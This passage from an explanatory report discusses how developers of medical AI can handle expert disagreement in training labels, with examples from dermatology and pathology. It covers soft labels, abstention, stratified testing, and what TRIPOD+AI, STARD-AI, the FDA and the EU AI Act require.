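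In practice, the weighting may change the labels little. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists labeled 204 skin images for seven features. One disagreed with the rest much more than they disagreed with each other. Even so, in 200 of the images, the weighting algorithm's labels differed from the majority vote on at most one feature. Using a panel instead of a single dermatologist made more difference. A model trained on the algorithm's labels detected 75 features that a model trained on one dermatologist's labels missed, and missed 34 that the other model detected.

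*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which used crowdsourced labels of vehicles in Indian traffic, found that majority-vote labels produced better models than labels from STAPLE, another method that estimates raters' reliability. Weighting raters is more likely to help when they differ greatly in skill and few of them label each case.

### An intermediate class

The developer can add a third label, "uncertain", and decide in advance when it applies, such as when neither diagnosis gets at least six votes. The model then learns to recognise doubtful lesions as their own group. Measured sensitivity may rise while fewer patients get a definite answer, as with EarliPoint's borderline result.

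A vote-based middle class has the weakness described for melanoma, that a larger panel will put more lesions in it. It can also mix lesions whose slides are blurred, lesions that really are between a mole and a melanoma, and lesions that pathologists judge by different criteria. A model could learn to spot blurred slides and seem to have learned something about skin.

### Abstention

A rater can decline to label a disputed lesion, a developer can leave it out of the dataset, and a finished model can refer it to a pathologist. Gitau recommends referral for borderline bone marrow cells. If a model puts the probability of a plasma cell at 52%, he would rather it left the cell unclassified than reported a plasma cell and perhaps helped to start a patient on chemotherapy. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about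 70% of the time. Gitau notes that modern networks tend to be overconfident.

Researchers can lose experts' abstentions when they build labels. In Wong and colleagues' study, experts could mark an image "not sure", but the researchers did not use those marks. They counted any deposit that an expert left unmarked as absent, so an image marked only "not sure" counted as a "no" from that expert.

Leaving disputed cases out of training does little harm if there are plenty of others, and a developer can still keep their images as unknowns, as positive-unlabelled learning does with undiagnosed patients. Leaving disputed cases out of the test set is riskier. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, sorted skin cases by how much a panel of three dermatologists agreed. The table gives the share of cases in one of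 their two datasets where the reference diagnosis was among the first three suggestions.

| Panel | AI | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two of three agreed | 75% | 75% |
| All three disagreed | 63% | 62% |

Testing only on unanimous cases would overstate how well the AI does in a real clinic, while testing only on disputed cases would make it look equal to dermatologists, who scored ten points higher when the panel agreed. In the second dataset, the dermatologists led by 11 to 23 points at every level of agreement. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that an independent expert's score falls when the experts who supplied the labels disagreed. A developer can avoid both distortions by keeping every case and reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

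### Later outcomes

To make an outcome label, the developer chooses an event and a period, such as death from melanoma within ten years, and looks up what happened to each patient. The label depends much less on pathologists' opinions. Gonzalez and colleagues report that models trained on follow-up data can predict prognosis and response to treatment from slide features that pathologists cannot see.

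For the disputed lesion, though, surgery causes the problem described for melanoma, because a patient who is well ten years later gets the same label whether the lesion was harmless or the operation cured it. Follow-up also takes years, and treatments may change in that time. An outcome label is most useful when treatment was similar for everyone, or when the question is how patients do after the usual treatment.

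### One model, several definitions

A developer can also write out each competing definition, label the same patients under each one, run one fixed model on them, and publish every score, as Dutta and colleagues did for sepsis. Readers still have to decide which score applies to them.

The method also requires raters to record the details on which the definitions differ. If the file contains only "melanoma", nobody can work out what the label would have been under stricter criteria. If raters had also recorded the lesion's thickness, ulceration and dividing cells, a developer could relabel it when the criteria changed, without a new panel. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that classifications change over time but most of the cells and tissue features behind them do not, and they suggest training models to recognise those features. Raters can disagree about features too, as the four dermatologists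 did, so recording them reduces disagreement but does not remove it.

### When raters use different criteria

Suppose that all eight pathologists are certain of their answers, but the five who chose melanoma use a broad definition that includes this lesion, and the three who chose mole use a strict one that excludes it. The probability of melanoma is then 1 under the broad definition and 0 under the strict one. The soft label is still 0.625, because it averages across the two definitions. If the developer had hired three pathologists who use the broad definition and five who use the strict one, the label for the same lesion would have been 0.375.

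The label would also be 0.625 if all eight shared one definition but found the slide hard to read. Telling a patient there is a 62.5% chance of melanoma might be reasonable in that case, but not when the definitions differ.

Singh and colleagues argue that when raters legitimately disagree, a model should learn how their answers split. This is convincing for politeness, which depends on what people think, but a patient with a skin lesion wants to know about the lesion itself. A label of 0.625 is still a meaningful estimate of how likely the next pathologist from the same pool is to say "melanoma", which is useful to someone deciding whether to seek a second opinion. It should not be presented as the probability that the patient has melanoma.

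Another option is to avoid averaging all the experts' labels together. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes a method for text that trains a separate classifier on each annotator's answers, then combines the classifiers' answers into a majority label. A developer who wants to keep two definitions separate would have to leave out that last step. Wong and colleagues also trained a separate network on each expert's labels, and the pattern of agreement among the networks was similar to the pattern among the experts. A developer could also group pathologists who tend to agree and average only within each group.

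This works best if the raters fall into clear groups, and they may not. Gitau thinks that specialists apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. If eight pathologists have eight slightly different thresholds, their average is a fair estimate of the profession's threshold, and the objection is much weaker. Developers can test this by giving all eight the same written definition and asking them to reread a sample. Any disagreement that disappears probably came from differing definitions.

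Whatever label the developer trains on, it is best to keep each vote, with a code for the rater and the criteria used. The developer can then recalculate majority labels, soft labels and Dawid–Skene estimates, which is impossible if only a final label such as "melanoma" was saved. Lionetti and colleagues recommend publishing such data, though they acknowledge that privacy can be an obstacle.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

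*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is one of two reporting guidelines that cover most studies of medical AI. It sets out a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models. Under item 8a, researchers should define the outcome they predict, explain how and when they assessed it, and give their reasons for choosing it. If assessing the outcome takes judgement, they should also describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. The checklist covers only reporting, not how to build or test a model.

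STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for studies that compare an AI test with a reference standard, dates from September 2025 (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It extends the 2015 STARD checklist, under which researchers should explain why they chose their reference standard if alternatives exist. They should also report the reasons for its cut-offs, whether those assessing the reference standard knew the test result, and how they handled indeterminate results (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*).

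The US FDA's nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025 defines a reference standard as "the best available representative truth" about each patient's condition. The FDA recommends that companies describe how they established the standard, how uncertain it is, and how they handled equivocal cases. If clinicians determined the standard, the FDA recommends reporting the grading protocol, how the company combined the clinicians' verdicts, and how much those verdicts varied. It also recommends that annotators work without seeing one another's decisions and that the reference standard reflect the clinical task. The listed recommendations do not include justifying the chosen definition over competing ones.

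Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Developers must manage how they label data and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This comes close to requiring them to state how they define a condition. But Gitau points out that the Act does not specify what quality means when labels are inherently ambiguous.

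The article does not yet apply to medical devices. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act and moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and access to essential services. A device on the market before its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly.

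The duty could also shrink before 2028. The amendment lets the European Commission limit requirements, including those in Article 10, where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. A separate proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

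The two reporting guidelines therefore come closest to requiring a justification of both the definition and the labelling, but they govern what researchers publish, not which products companies can sell. A short justification would probably be enough. For example, the developer of a sepsis model could truthfully write that Sepsis-3 is the current international consensus definition. None of these four documents requires the developer to report how the model scores under SEP-1.
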